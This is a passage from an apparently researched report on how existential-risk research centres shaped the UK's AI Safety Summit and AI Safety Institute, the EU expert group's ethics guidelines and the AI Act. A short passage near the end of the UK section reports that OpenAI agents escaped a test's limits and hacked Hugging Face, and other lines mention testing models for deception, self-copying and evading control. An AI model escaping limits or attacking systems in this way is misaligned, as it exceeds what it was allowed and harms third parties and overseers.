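The peers cited a longer treatment of misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which 26 authors had published in February 2018 after a workshop in Oxford. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led the work, and the other contributors included staff of OpenAI. They considered only technologies that existed or seemed plausible within about five years, so they wrote little about extinction. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, new ones possible, and attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. For example, a criminal who wants to trick a particular person into opening a harmful email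 must first spend time researching them. A program that did the research and wrote the email could target thousands of people just as carefully.

Brundage, Avin and their co-authors wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to think about misuse before they published. They also recommended practices from computer security such as "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Taskforce that ministers set up in 2023 planned to use red teaming, but AI companies were already using it by then, so the plan is only weak evidence that these recommendations influenced the Taskforce.

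The report may have mattered more for the contacts it created. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both co-wrote it, later helped to found the AI company Anthropic. In 2021 Clark and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. *Future Proof* called the same year for a government unit to track progress in AI. The idea of a state body with its own expertise in AI was therefore older than ChatGPT, as Kingdon's theory would suggest.

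### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The main events of 2023 followed each other quickly:

- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.
- **24 April:** The UK government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- **24 May:** The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
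- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction.
- **June:** Sunak announces a summit on AI safety, and the government appoints Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce.
- **7 September:** The Taskforce changes its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **26 October:** Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute.
- **1–2 November:** The UK hosts the summit at Bletchley Park.

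In its letter, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists. The letter got a great deal of press coverage, but no company stopped and no government forced one to. A week after the letter, British ministers published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators.

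The Center for AI Safety's statement began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed it, as did the heads of the three companies that Sunak had just met.

Sunak had already raised the subject by then. At the meeting on 24 May, he and the company heads discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* pointed out that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged such a danger. The extinction statement came six days later, so it cannot have prompted him.

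The £100 million is older still, and ministers did not at first intend it only for safety. In May Sunak was still saying that the Taskforce would help Britain develop AI and improve public services. By September its mission was to bring researchers into government to assess the dangers of the most advanced models, according to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). If researchers influenced the Taskforce, they did so mostly by changing the purpose of the money.

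Hogarth was a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI, and he reported directly to the prime minister, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to oversee AI research*. He had not worked for any of the centres, but he shared their main worry. In April he had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". When he arrived in June, the science department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth credited him with much of the government's early work on AI safety.

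At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint declaration warning of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, also lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes of risk. "Alignment" is the researchers' word for making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, and few diplomats would have used it a year earlier. The declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". It also covers human rights, bias and privacy, so each side in the argument about the summit's priorities could find its concerns there.

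The summaries of the summit's round tables are more explicit. Participants in the session on losing control of AI agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but had too little evidence to rule one out for future models. They thought restrictions on some development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. This is the closest an official British text came to FLI's request. However, the government published the summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) as chair of the summit, and stated that they were not its own policy.

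CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the declaration as an important step forward. But he also wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that the safety policies six companies had published the week before lacked key details, and that methods for testing AI were still immature. He wanted the next summit to produce international standards and monitoring.

### People from the centres

Several people and organisations connected with the centres worked on the Taskforce or the summit. Some had worked at a centre, while others only shared a funder or a cause with one.

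| Person or organisation | Part in the Taskforce or summit | Connection with the centres |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Joined the Taskforce in October 2023 | Earlier led research in FHI's AI governance programme |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Lent staff to the science department, wrote memos for officials, spoke at the summit | Grew out of that programme |
| Jess Whittlestone | Advised officials before the summit | Worked at CSER, then at CLTR |
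| FLI and CLTR | Summit guests | Two of the centres themselves |
| David Krueger | Helped to plan the Taskforce's research | Received grants from two funds that also paid for the APPG for Future Generations |
| Paul Christiano | Sat on the Taskforce's advisory board | Had advised Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder |
| Yoshua Bengio | Sat on the Taskforce's advisory board | Signed FLI's letter |

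Leung is the best documented link between the research centres and the government. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its second progress report that she had joined from OpenAI, where she had worked on rules for the most advanced AI. The AI Safety Institute (2024) made her its chief technology officer within months. But she had worked at OpenAI more recently than at FHI, so officials may have hired her mainly for what she had learned at the company.

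The account of GovAI's work comes from its own *Annual Report 2023*, which it wrote partly for donors. The secondments did take place, and they gave GovAI more access than a committee witness would have, but the report does not link any memo to a decision. There is stronger evidence for Whittlestone's role because TIME described it before the summit. According to the magazine's profile of her, she spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical details of AI policy.

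Krueger and Christiano's only connection to the centres is a shared source of funding. Both had their own reasons to worry about advanced AI, and both were qualified for the work, so the shared funding is weak evidence that a centre influenced the Taskforce through them.

The older university centres, FHI and CSER, were mostly absent. By the end of October the Taskforce had eleven partner organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and two research groups that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, ARC Evals and Apollo Research. FHI, CSER, FLI, CLTR and GovAI were not partners. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society organisations as guests, including FLI, CLTR and GovAI but not FHI or CSER. By 2023 officials wanted people who could run experiments on AI models, and the two university centres had few such people.

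The word "frontier" may show the researchers' influence on the official texts. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors, including Avin, Whittlestone and Leung, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which used "frontier" for highly capable models that might have dangerous abilities. Two months later the Taskforce added the word to its name, and the summit adopted it too. But the paper's co-authors also included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and that same month several of the companies founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Officials could have picked up the term from the researchers or from the companies.

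Officials adopted much less of the paper's substance. Anderljung and colleagues discussed safety standards, a supervisory authority with enforcement powers, and licences to develop the most advanced models. The UK introduced none of these in 2023. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. He preferred that the government first build up its ability to test models.

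### Other explanations

The release of ChatGPT explains most of the timing of the summit and institute. The chair of a Lords inquiry into language models said when opening its first hearing in September 2023 that the technology had entered public awareness when ChatGPT arrived (Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023)). The centres had warned about AI for years, but their warnings had not led to an institution. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that policymakers had woken up to the technology "quite abruptly", and did not claim credit for it.

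Well-known scientists made the warnings respectable. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and newspapers around the world reported it. Just before the summit, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) that humanity might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They called for regulators to have access to models before release, and for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper came too late to influence the choice of the summit's subject.

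Hinton's and Bengio's influence was only partly independent of the centres. Bengio had signed FLI's letter, and Krueger and Stuart Russell, an adviser to both FLI and CSER, helped write the October paper. The centres had spent a decade making it easier for mainstream scientists to discuss existential risk, though a scientist of Hinton's standing could have done so anyway.

The company heads had the most direct access. Three met Sunak in May, and the next month their companies promised to give the government early access to their models. Without that promise, the Taskforce would have had much less to test. The companies also stood to benefit from a body that would examine their models but have no legal power over them.

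Sunak also wanted the summit to help Britain lead on AI. Britain could not match American or Chinese spending on the technology, but a summit on risk gave it a field in which it could lead. Afterwards, ministers told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety".

Comparing countries, as Haas recommended, helps a little. ChatGPT reached almost every rich country at about the same time, but Britain held the first such summit and announced its institute a few days before the United States did, which suggests some local cause. FHI, CSER, CLTR and GovAI were all in Britain, but so were Google DeepMind's headquarters and Sunak, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

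Britain would probably have held some sort of AI summit, and spent money on AI, even if none of the centres had existed, so their counterfactual score for those decisions might be 10%. The centres deserve more credit for the emphasis on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. If the government had heard only from companies and trade bodies, it might have held a summit about growth and spent the money on British language models. A joint score of 30% or 40% for the centres and the people they had trained is plausible for that emphasis, but it is a guess.

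### Had a funded network captured policy?

In autumn 2023 several journalists and campaigners argued that the researchers had too much influence. Politico reported in September that people linked to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans, and in October it described a network of billionaire-funded AI advisers in Washington. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology wrote that the reporting showed funded policy fellows had "infiltrated" the UK and US governments.

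The most detailed British version was The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), from a non-profit group of journalists. It described the Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and examined four people:

- **Paul Christiano** had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was advising Open Philanthropy in 2017 when it gave OpenAI $30 million, and he shared a house with its executive director.
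- **Matt Clifford**, who helped to organise the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind.
- **Yoshua Bengio** ran an institute that had received about $10 million from Google.
- **David Krueger** had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

The government's answer was mostly procedural. The Taskforce had already said that the science department's normal conflict-of-interest rules would apply to all appointments. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reports that the department did not reply when journalists asked what this meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

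The individual facts are serious and need a better answer than that, but they do not prove capture. The Taskforce's first advisory board had seven members, and The Citizens left out the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security, and a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his $2.3 million, although academics normally spend grants of this size on students and equipment. Neither account identifies a decision that the four people changed.

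The two accusations also need different evidence. One would expect weak rules if AI companies had captured policy, but presumably strict ones if effective altruists had, since many of the researchers were asking for licences. The UK chose voluntary commitments, which suited the companies better. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, told the Lords in September 2023 that there was a "very serious danger of regulatory capture" by large technology firms.

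Later appointments have strengthened this version of the complaint. In 2025 Sunak sought official advice on becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), and he later took the post. In 2026 Anthropic hired Clifford for what Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called a "global lobbying role". He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, which Onwurah saw as a clear conflict of interest. These appointments cannot show what either man thought in 2023, but they give the public a reason to ask about it.

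On 30 October 2023 more than 100 civil society organisations wrote to Sunak that the summit was a "missed opportunity". They objected that the meeting was closed, that it concentrated on speculative risks, and that it had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affected most (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). Their examples included algorithms that fire people or unfairly refuse them loans. The Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group helped to coordinate the letter, and Amnesty International signed it.

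Clifford had explained earlier in the month that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting of about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Sunak defended the subject of existential risk by saying that people need not lose sleep over it now, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised.

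The guest list supports part of the complaint, since it includes 40 companies and industry bodies and no trade unions. But it also includes several organisations known for work on present-day harms, such as the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Mozilla, which had signed the letter. They attended, although they had not chosen the agenda.

Some of the existential-risk researchers partly agreed with the critics, who had said the centres wanted a narrow agenda. Whittlestone had urged officials to involve experts on AI ethics, and she told TIME that she was "almost worrying" that attention to extreme risks had gone too far. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that work on frontier AI must not detract from dealing with harms to vulnerable people.

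### The institute since Bletchley

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By the following February it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before companies released them, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). The tests examined whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they might affect society, how well their safeguards worked, and whether they could copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful AI. Nine companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models. Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy around this time. The two new research directors came from Google DeepMind and from neuroscience at Oxford, so the institute's scientific leadership had little to do with the centres.

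Dobbe had doubted whether such tests could show that a model was safe. He argued that engineers in aviation and nuclear power examine a whole system, including the people who use it, whereas a laboratory test covers only the model. He also feared that official certificates would protect the big companies. The institute does not issue certificates, and it does study how people use AI. But its tests can find a dangerous ability more easily than rule one out, which limits what ministers can conclude from a good result.

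The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This moved it further from the concerns of the civil society groups than from those of the existential-risk researchers. In late 2026 it was still researching alignment, how to control AI systems that do not behave as intended, and whether they can evade human control.

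The AI Security Institute has also grown. It says its budget is £66 million a year, and it has more than 100 technical staff. It still tests leading models before their release, and it has over £15 million for grants. Leung is its vice-chair and has served as the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she is probably the most senior British official to have come out of any of the centres. The institute is a funded body that does the work, which is the last of the five steps, and few of the centres' other causes in Britain have got that far.

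The UK government has not introduced binding rules on AI. In its manifesto for the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After winning, Labour repeated the aim in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, but did not name a bill. Ministers then postponed the legislation more than once.

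In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Whittlestone had hoped in 2023 that the summit would lead to something better than "pinky promises from companies", but three years later the government was still relying on voluntary commitments.

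## Why did long-term risk become a footnote in the EU's AI ethics guidelines?

The European Union also started with voluntary rules for AI. In June 2018, the European Commission set up the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). Its main tasks were to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI and to advise the EU and its member states on policy and investment. The first draft of the guidelines, from December 2018, had a section on long-term dangers such as AI that improves itself. The final version, from April 2019, mentions those dangers only in a footnote, which says that many members thought them unrealistic.

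### Members and rules

Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz who belonged to the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, but only four philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta also counted trade associations as industry, which brought its share to 26 members, or half the group. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) noted that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member. The group's list gives his affiliation as an investment company, not CSER or the Future of Life Institute.

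Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members had to adopt their documents by consensus if they could, and vote only if that failed. Anyone who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. These rules made it hard for one camp to impose its views and gave a determined minority a good deal of power over any disputed passage, especially as the group had only nine months to finish.

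### Section 5.5 of the draft

In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the group listed five "critical concerns". Four were about uses of AI that already existed or soon might: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, covered "potential longer-term concerns" and gave three examples:

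- **Artificial consciousness.** If AI systems had subjective experiences, they might suffer in large numbers, and some might need rights.
- **Artificial moral agents.** If systems reached their own moral judgments and acted on them, it would be harder to hold humans responsible for the results.
- **Self-improving general AI.** A system able to build more powerful successors might drift away from human values, even if its designers had carefully built them in, because nobody could guarantee that its goals would survive repeated redesign.

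Only the third is close to the centres' main concern about AI. The first is closer to Metzinger's interests, and he complained in March 2019 that the group had left artificial consciousness unresolved.

The group conceded that such scenarios might be very unlikely, but argued that they could cause very great harm. It therefore wanted to keep considering them and to fund research to reduce the uncertainty. Beckstead and Ord had made much the same argument in their 2014 chapter for the British government. The request was modest, since a footnote said that research on self-improving AI should meet safety conditions but did not specify any.

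Even so, the group described section 5.5 as "highly controversial", said that members had not agreed on it, and asked the public for comments.

### The dispute

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft guidelines, but according to Smuha they were as divided as the group's members. The clearest split was over whether to include general AI and artificial moral agents. The group argued about this until the last hour of its last meeting before adopting the guidelines. Most members accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but they could not agree that general AI and artificial moral agents were among those risks.

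The final wording reflects that compromise. The guidelines still have a short paragraph calling for regular assessments of longer-term concerns, so Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the change when they wrote that the section had "disappeared completely". But the paragraph no longer names any particular danger. The final version moved the examples to the footnote and dropped the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its original values.

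Metzinger defended the original section. He told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely but that the group should not ignore them. Late in the drafting, he worked on new wording with Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk. Häggström reports that none of it reached the final version, and quotes Metzinger's complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

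On the other side, according to Klöver and Fanta, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The article is based on interviews with Metzinger and other members, but it does not identify who described the threats and quotes neither Dignum nor Floridi. Smuha independently confirms that the dispute was serious.

Floridi had explained his doubts about such scenarios well before the group existed, in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* He argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, since nobody knew how to begin building one, and that worrying about them was an irresponsible distraction from real problems. If he still believed this in 2019, he would have had good reason to oppose the section, because including the worry in official guidelines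 would have made it more respectable. His argument now looks weaker in one respect, since the UK's AI Safety Institute was testing models for a form of self-improvement by early 2024.

Industry lobbying explains the move of long-term risk to a footnote less well than it explains other changes to the guidelines. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons and citizen scoring. Metzinger said that industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the guidelines. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, said that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology trade association, had pressed for this deletion. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. The group kept these uses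 in the guidelines but called them "concerns" that developers should weigh.

On general AI, however, Smuha writes that the divisions often did not follow the members' backgrounds. Dignum and Floridi were both academics, and Floridi worked at Oxford, as did FHI's researchers. Companies may have been glad that the section was cut, but the evidence suggests that it was cut because experts disagreed. The best-known ethicists in the Commission's group disagreed about whether the problem was real. Haas's theory would predict the result, because a network of experts has most influence when its members agree about what causes a problem.

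Every member signed, so Tallinn must have too, and nobody wrote a dissenting opinion. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. If the reported threats were real, the section's opponents were willing to risk more over it than its supporters were.

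### The Asilomar AI Principles

One of FLI's texts, the Asilomar AI Principles, reached the group less directly. FLI published the principles in 2017 and named them after the Californian conference centre where researchers had discussed them. Most of the 23 principles are about research and general values such as safety, privacy and shared benefit. Five are about longer-term issues, including the need to plan against catastrophic or existential risks and to place strict controls on AI that improves itself.

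The group's draft adopted five ethical principles from AI4People, a project led by Floridi: do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair, and be able to explain how a system works. AI4People had condensed these from six existing sets, including FLI's Asilomar principles, and the draft named all six in a footnote, with Asilomar first. Four members of the group had co-written the AI4People paper, including Floridi and Dignum, who reportedly threatened to leave over long-term risk. The two had therefore also helped to bring FLI's principles into the draft.

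The group did not adopt FLI's views on extinction. Under "do no harm", it wrote about dignity, privacy, safety, discrimination and the environment, but not about catastrophes or self-improving systems. The parts of the Asilomar principles that remained were mostly those shared with the other five sources, which included a House of Lords report and a declaration from the University of Montreal. The citation therefore shows that FLI had become a recognised voice on AI ethics, but it is weak evidence that FLI changed the EU text. The final guidelines omitted the list of sources and reduced the five principles to four by dropping "do good".

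### What CSER asked for

Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER replied to the consultation. Their *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* did not mention general AI or section 5.5, although the group had asked for comments on that section. The closest they came to the subject was writing that the popular "robot apocalypse" story had "obvious shortcomings" and that it might be more productive to describe AI as a technology with both good and harmful uses.

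Instead, they answered the group's more practical question about additional ways to make AI trustworthy. Most of their suggestions came from the 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that CSER had helped to write. These included mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended, and security features built into AI chips. They also suggested letting customers use a powerful system through a central provider without getting a copy of it, so that the provider could limit harmful uses.

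Avin and Belfield may have judged that practical requests were more likely to succeed than a defence of the disputed section. But their centre, which was founded to study existential risk, gave the section no public support while the group was deciding whether to keep it.

The texts allow a fairly direct comparison for five of the requests:

| CSER's request | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
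|---|---|---|
| Keep robustness and safety as separate requirements | Separate | Merged into "technical robustness and safety" |
| Use red teams | Mentions adversarial tests "whenever feasible" | Recommends red teams by name |
| Consider protection for whistleblowers | Asks whether employees can report problems | Calls for whistleblowers to have due protection |
| Assess risks before publishing sensitive research | Absent | Absent |
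| Monitor computing hardware and other inputs to AI, where appropriate | Absent | Absent |

Red teaming is the best match because, although the group already had the basic idea, the more specific term appears only after CSER proposed it. But red teaming was common in computer security, and any of several hundred other respondents could have suggested it. Trade unions and civil liberties groups also had their own reasons to want whistleblower protection.

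The merger of robustness and safety is better evidence about CSER's influence, because Avin and Belfield had argued against it, and it was the only structural point on which CSER took a clear position. They compared AI to a bridge, which nobody would trust unless it was both resilient to attack and safe for its users, and they thought each quality needed its own requirement. The group kept both ideas but combined them into one requirement when it cut its list from ten to seven.

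The guidelines did not adopt the two requests that would have constrained AI research most, risk assessment before publication and the monitoring of hardware. This is understandable, since the guidelines were voluntary advice for companies and public bodies, and only a government could set up a system to monitor computer chips. The group's policy recommendations of June 2019 were a more natural place for such proposals. In Smuha's summary, the group asked the EU to consider binding rules for AI that could significantly affect people's lives, including duties to keep records, allow audits and accept oversight before a system goes into use. CSER had suggested chips that would make audits easier, but the group's proposals followed more directly from its own guidelines.

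### What passed into the 2020 White Paper

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI, an outline of possible legislation, on 19 February 2020. It says that the group's recommendations served as a resource for the White Paper and that the guidelines' seven requirements guided its later steps towards a law. The White Paper kept the guidelines' aim of "trustworthy" AI, and the duties it proposed for high-risk systems, including good data, record-keeping, robustness and human oversight, overlapped with the guidelines' requirements.

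Two months later, Metzinger and another member of the group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals, including one for 720 professorships in AI ethics. It had not waited for the group's final results or sent members the paper, which they read about in the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh welcomed the Commission's plan to check high-risk systems before sale, which resembled the oversight the group had recommended. But they objected that the checks would apply only to certain sectors, since the same software could do harm elsewhere.

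The White Paper did not take up the long-term scenarios, and comparing the texts gives little other support for the University of Cambridge's claim that CSER had "a significant influence" on it. Robustness and human oversight were in the group's draft before Avin and Belfield wrote to the group. CSER had supported some of the ideas that the Commission adopted, but it had not introduced them.

Even if the final guidelines had kept section 5.5, the White Paper would probably still have left out long-term risk. It also left out autonomous weapons, although the group's warning about them survived in the final guidelines and had far more political support. The European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 to call for talks on a binding ban. It seems unlikely that the Commission would have made room for a more speculative danger on which its own experts disagreed.

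## Did the Future of Life Institute shape the EU AI Act?

In April 2021, fourteen months after its White Paper, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that sorted AI systems by their intended use. A few uses would be illegal. "High-risk" uses, such as grading students or screening job applicants, would be subject to strict rules, and most others to few or none. The proposal made no provision for models that can write essays, sort CVs and answer medical questions, because they have no single intended use. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter on such models.

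The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lobbied for rules on general-purpose AI throughout the negotiations and published its main requests, so readers can compare them with the texts that followed. The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament then each adopt their own version, and all three institutions settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency, which drafts the Council's compromise texts, passes to a different country every six months.

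### Before ChatGPT

In August 2021 FLI asked the EU to make companies assess all the risks of an AI system, not just those of a single use. The *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021) gave the example of an AI that assesses students. The EU's proposed act would regulate the assessment, but not the same system's biased recommendations in teaching materials.

The Council at first moved to exempt general-purpose systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the presidency, added an article under which putting such a system on the market "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the law, according to the text in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The duties would fall on whoever used the system for a high-risk purpose. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, would have had to vouch for the model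 without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

Lilian Edwards, a law professor, also criticised the Slovenian text in an opinion for a British research body, according to Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022). ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that Virginia Dignum co-founded, warned that the burden might be too great for small companies. Dignum had reportedly opposed the expert group's section on long-term risk, so people could want these rules without worrying about extinction.

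The Future of Life Institute drafted its own articles for the Act in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It wanted developers to meet the law's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, follow its other requirements for high-risk systems as far as possible, and assess foreseeable misuse. An accredited outside body would check each system before it went on sale.

That same month France, which by then held the presidency, replaced the Slovenian article with new ones covering general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). Jones announced the change in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) under the headline "France backs major FLI position" and mentioned that FLI had just held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants.

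The timing fits FLI's claim, but the other evidence is weaker. FLI acknowledged in its own paper that several governments had commented on the Slovenian article and that France was already reviewing it. The workshop was for Parliament's staff, who do not write the Council's texts. FLI and France described general-purpose AI in similar words, but FLI had taken its definition almost unchanged from the Slovenian text.

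The Future of Life Institute (FLI) adapted its argument to its audience, as Rees did in the House of Lords. In its *AMA*, a question session on a forum for effective altruists, FLI's EU team named "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" as one of two priorities. Its May paper instead discussed biased models, a chatbot that had told someone to commit suicide, and the costs to small European firms.

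In September 2022 the Czech presidency put off deciding what developers had to do, leaving the Commission to work it out later in "implementing acts". On 25 October a letter to members of the European Parliament (MEPs), *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), asked for the law itself to impose all the high-risk requirements on developers. Its ten signatories included FLI, the think tank The Future Society, and the digital rights groups Access Now and European Digital Rights.

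On 6 December the Council adopted the Czech draft of the articles on general-purpose AI without changes, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. Developers would check their own compliance, and could avoid the duties by telling customers not to use a system for high-risk purposes.

Companies were also unhappy. In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), the German digital industry association Bitkom opposed covering general-purpose AI at all. It also disliked the implementing acts because it thought they gave the Commission too much say over a central question. FLI later objected to them too, arguing that they would delay the rules.

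Politico reported in 2022 that FLI had been effective in Brussels. The Council's text covered general-purpose AI by the end of that year, but without the outside checks that FLI had requested.

### Parliament's version and company lobbying

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. Parliament had not yet voted, so it had time to react. In March 2023 its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk.

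Lobbying of Parliament peaked that month, with 67 reported meetings on AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, found that MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff.

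Parliament retreated from the March proposal and in June adopted a narrower one, Article 28b. It covered "foundation models", which other companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of models that generate content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Foundation models would not automatically count as high-risk.

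Brakel and Uuk (2023) replied for FLI in July with *FLI Position Paper*. They welcomed Article 28b but thought it covered too little, because a developer might avoid the extra duties by keeping its model out of other companies' products. They preferred the Council's single broad category, with one set of duties for everything in it. They also wrote openly about chemical, biological and cyber weapons, which FLI had left out of its paper the year before.

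### The deal of December 2023

In October negotiators discussed a top tier of "very capable" models, which independent auditors would check regularly. Google asked governments to reject the tier, while Microsoft wanted the law to cover only that tier. In November France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

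France had reversed its position of eighteen months earlier. The most likely reason is Mistral, a French AI company founded in the meantime, whose lobbying was led by Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022. The German company Aleph Alpha met German policymakers, including ministers, twelve times between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Max Tegmark, FLI's president, publicly criticised O for lobbying on his former portfolio, as Fortune (2023) reported, but there is no sign that this changed either government's position.

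On 28 November Spain, which then held the presidency, offered a compromise with "only very limited obligations". The draft, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), reserved the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". A model counted as having the necessary capabilities if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By 6 December the negotiators had lowered the threshold to 10^25, or ten million billion billion operations.

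OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, far below either threshold. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, so the December threshold covered the most powerful model then on sale, which the November one would not have done. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, so a company can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models that fall below the threshold.

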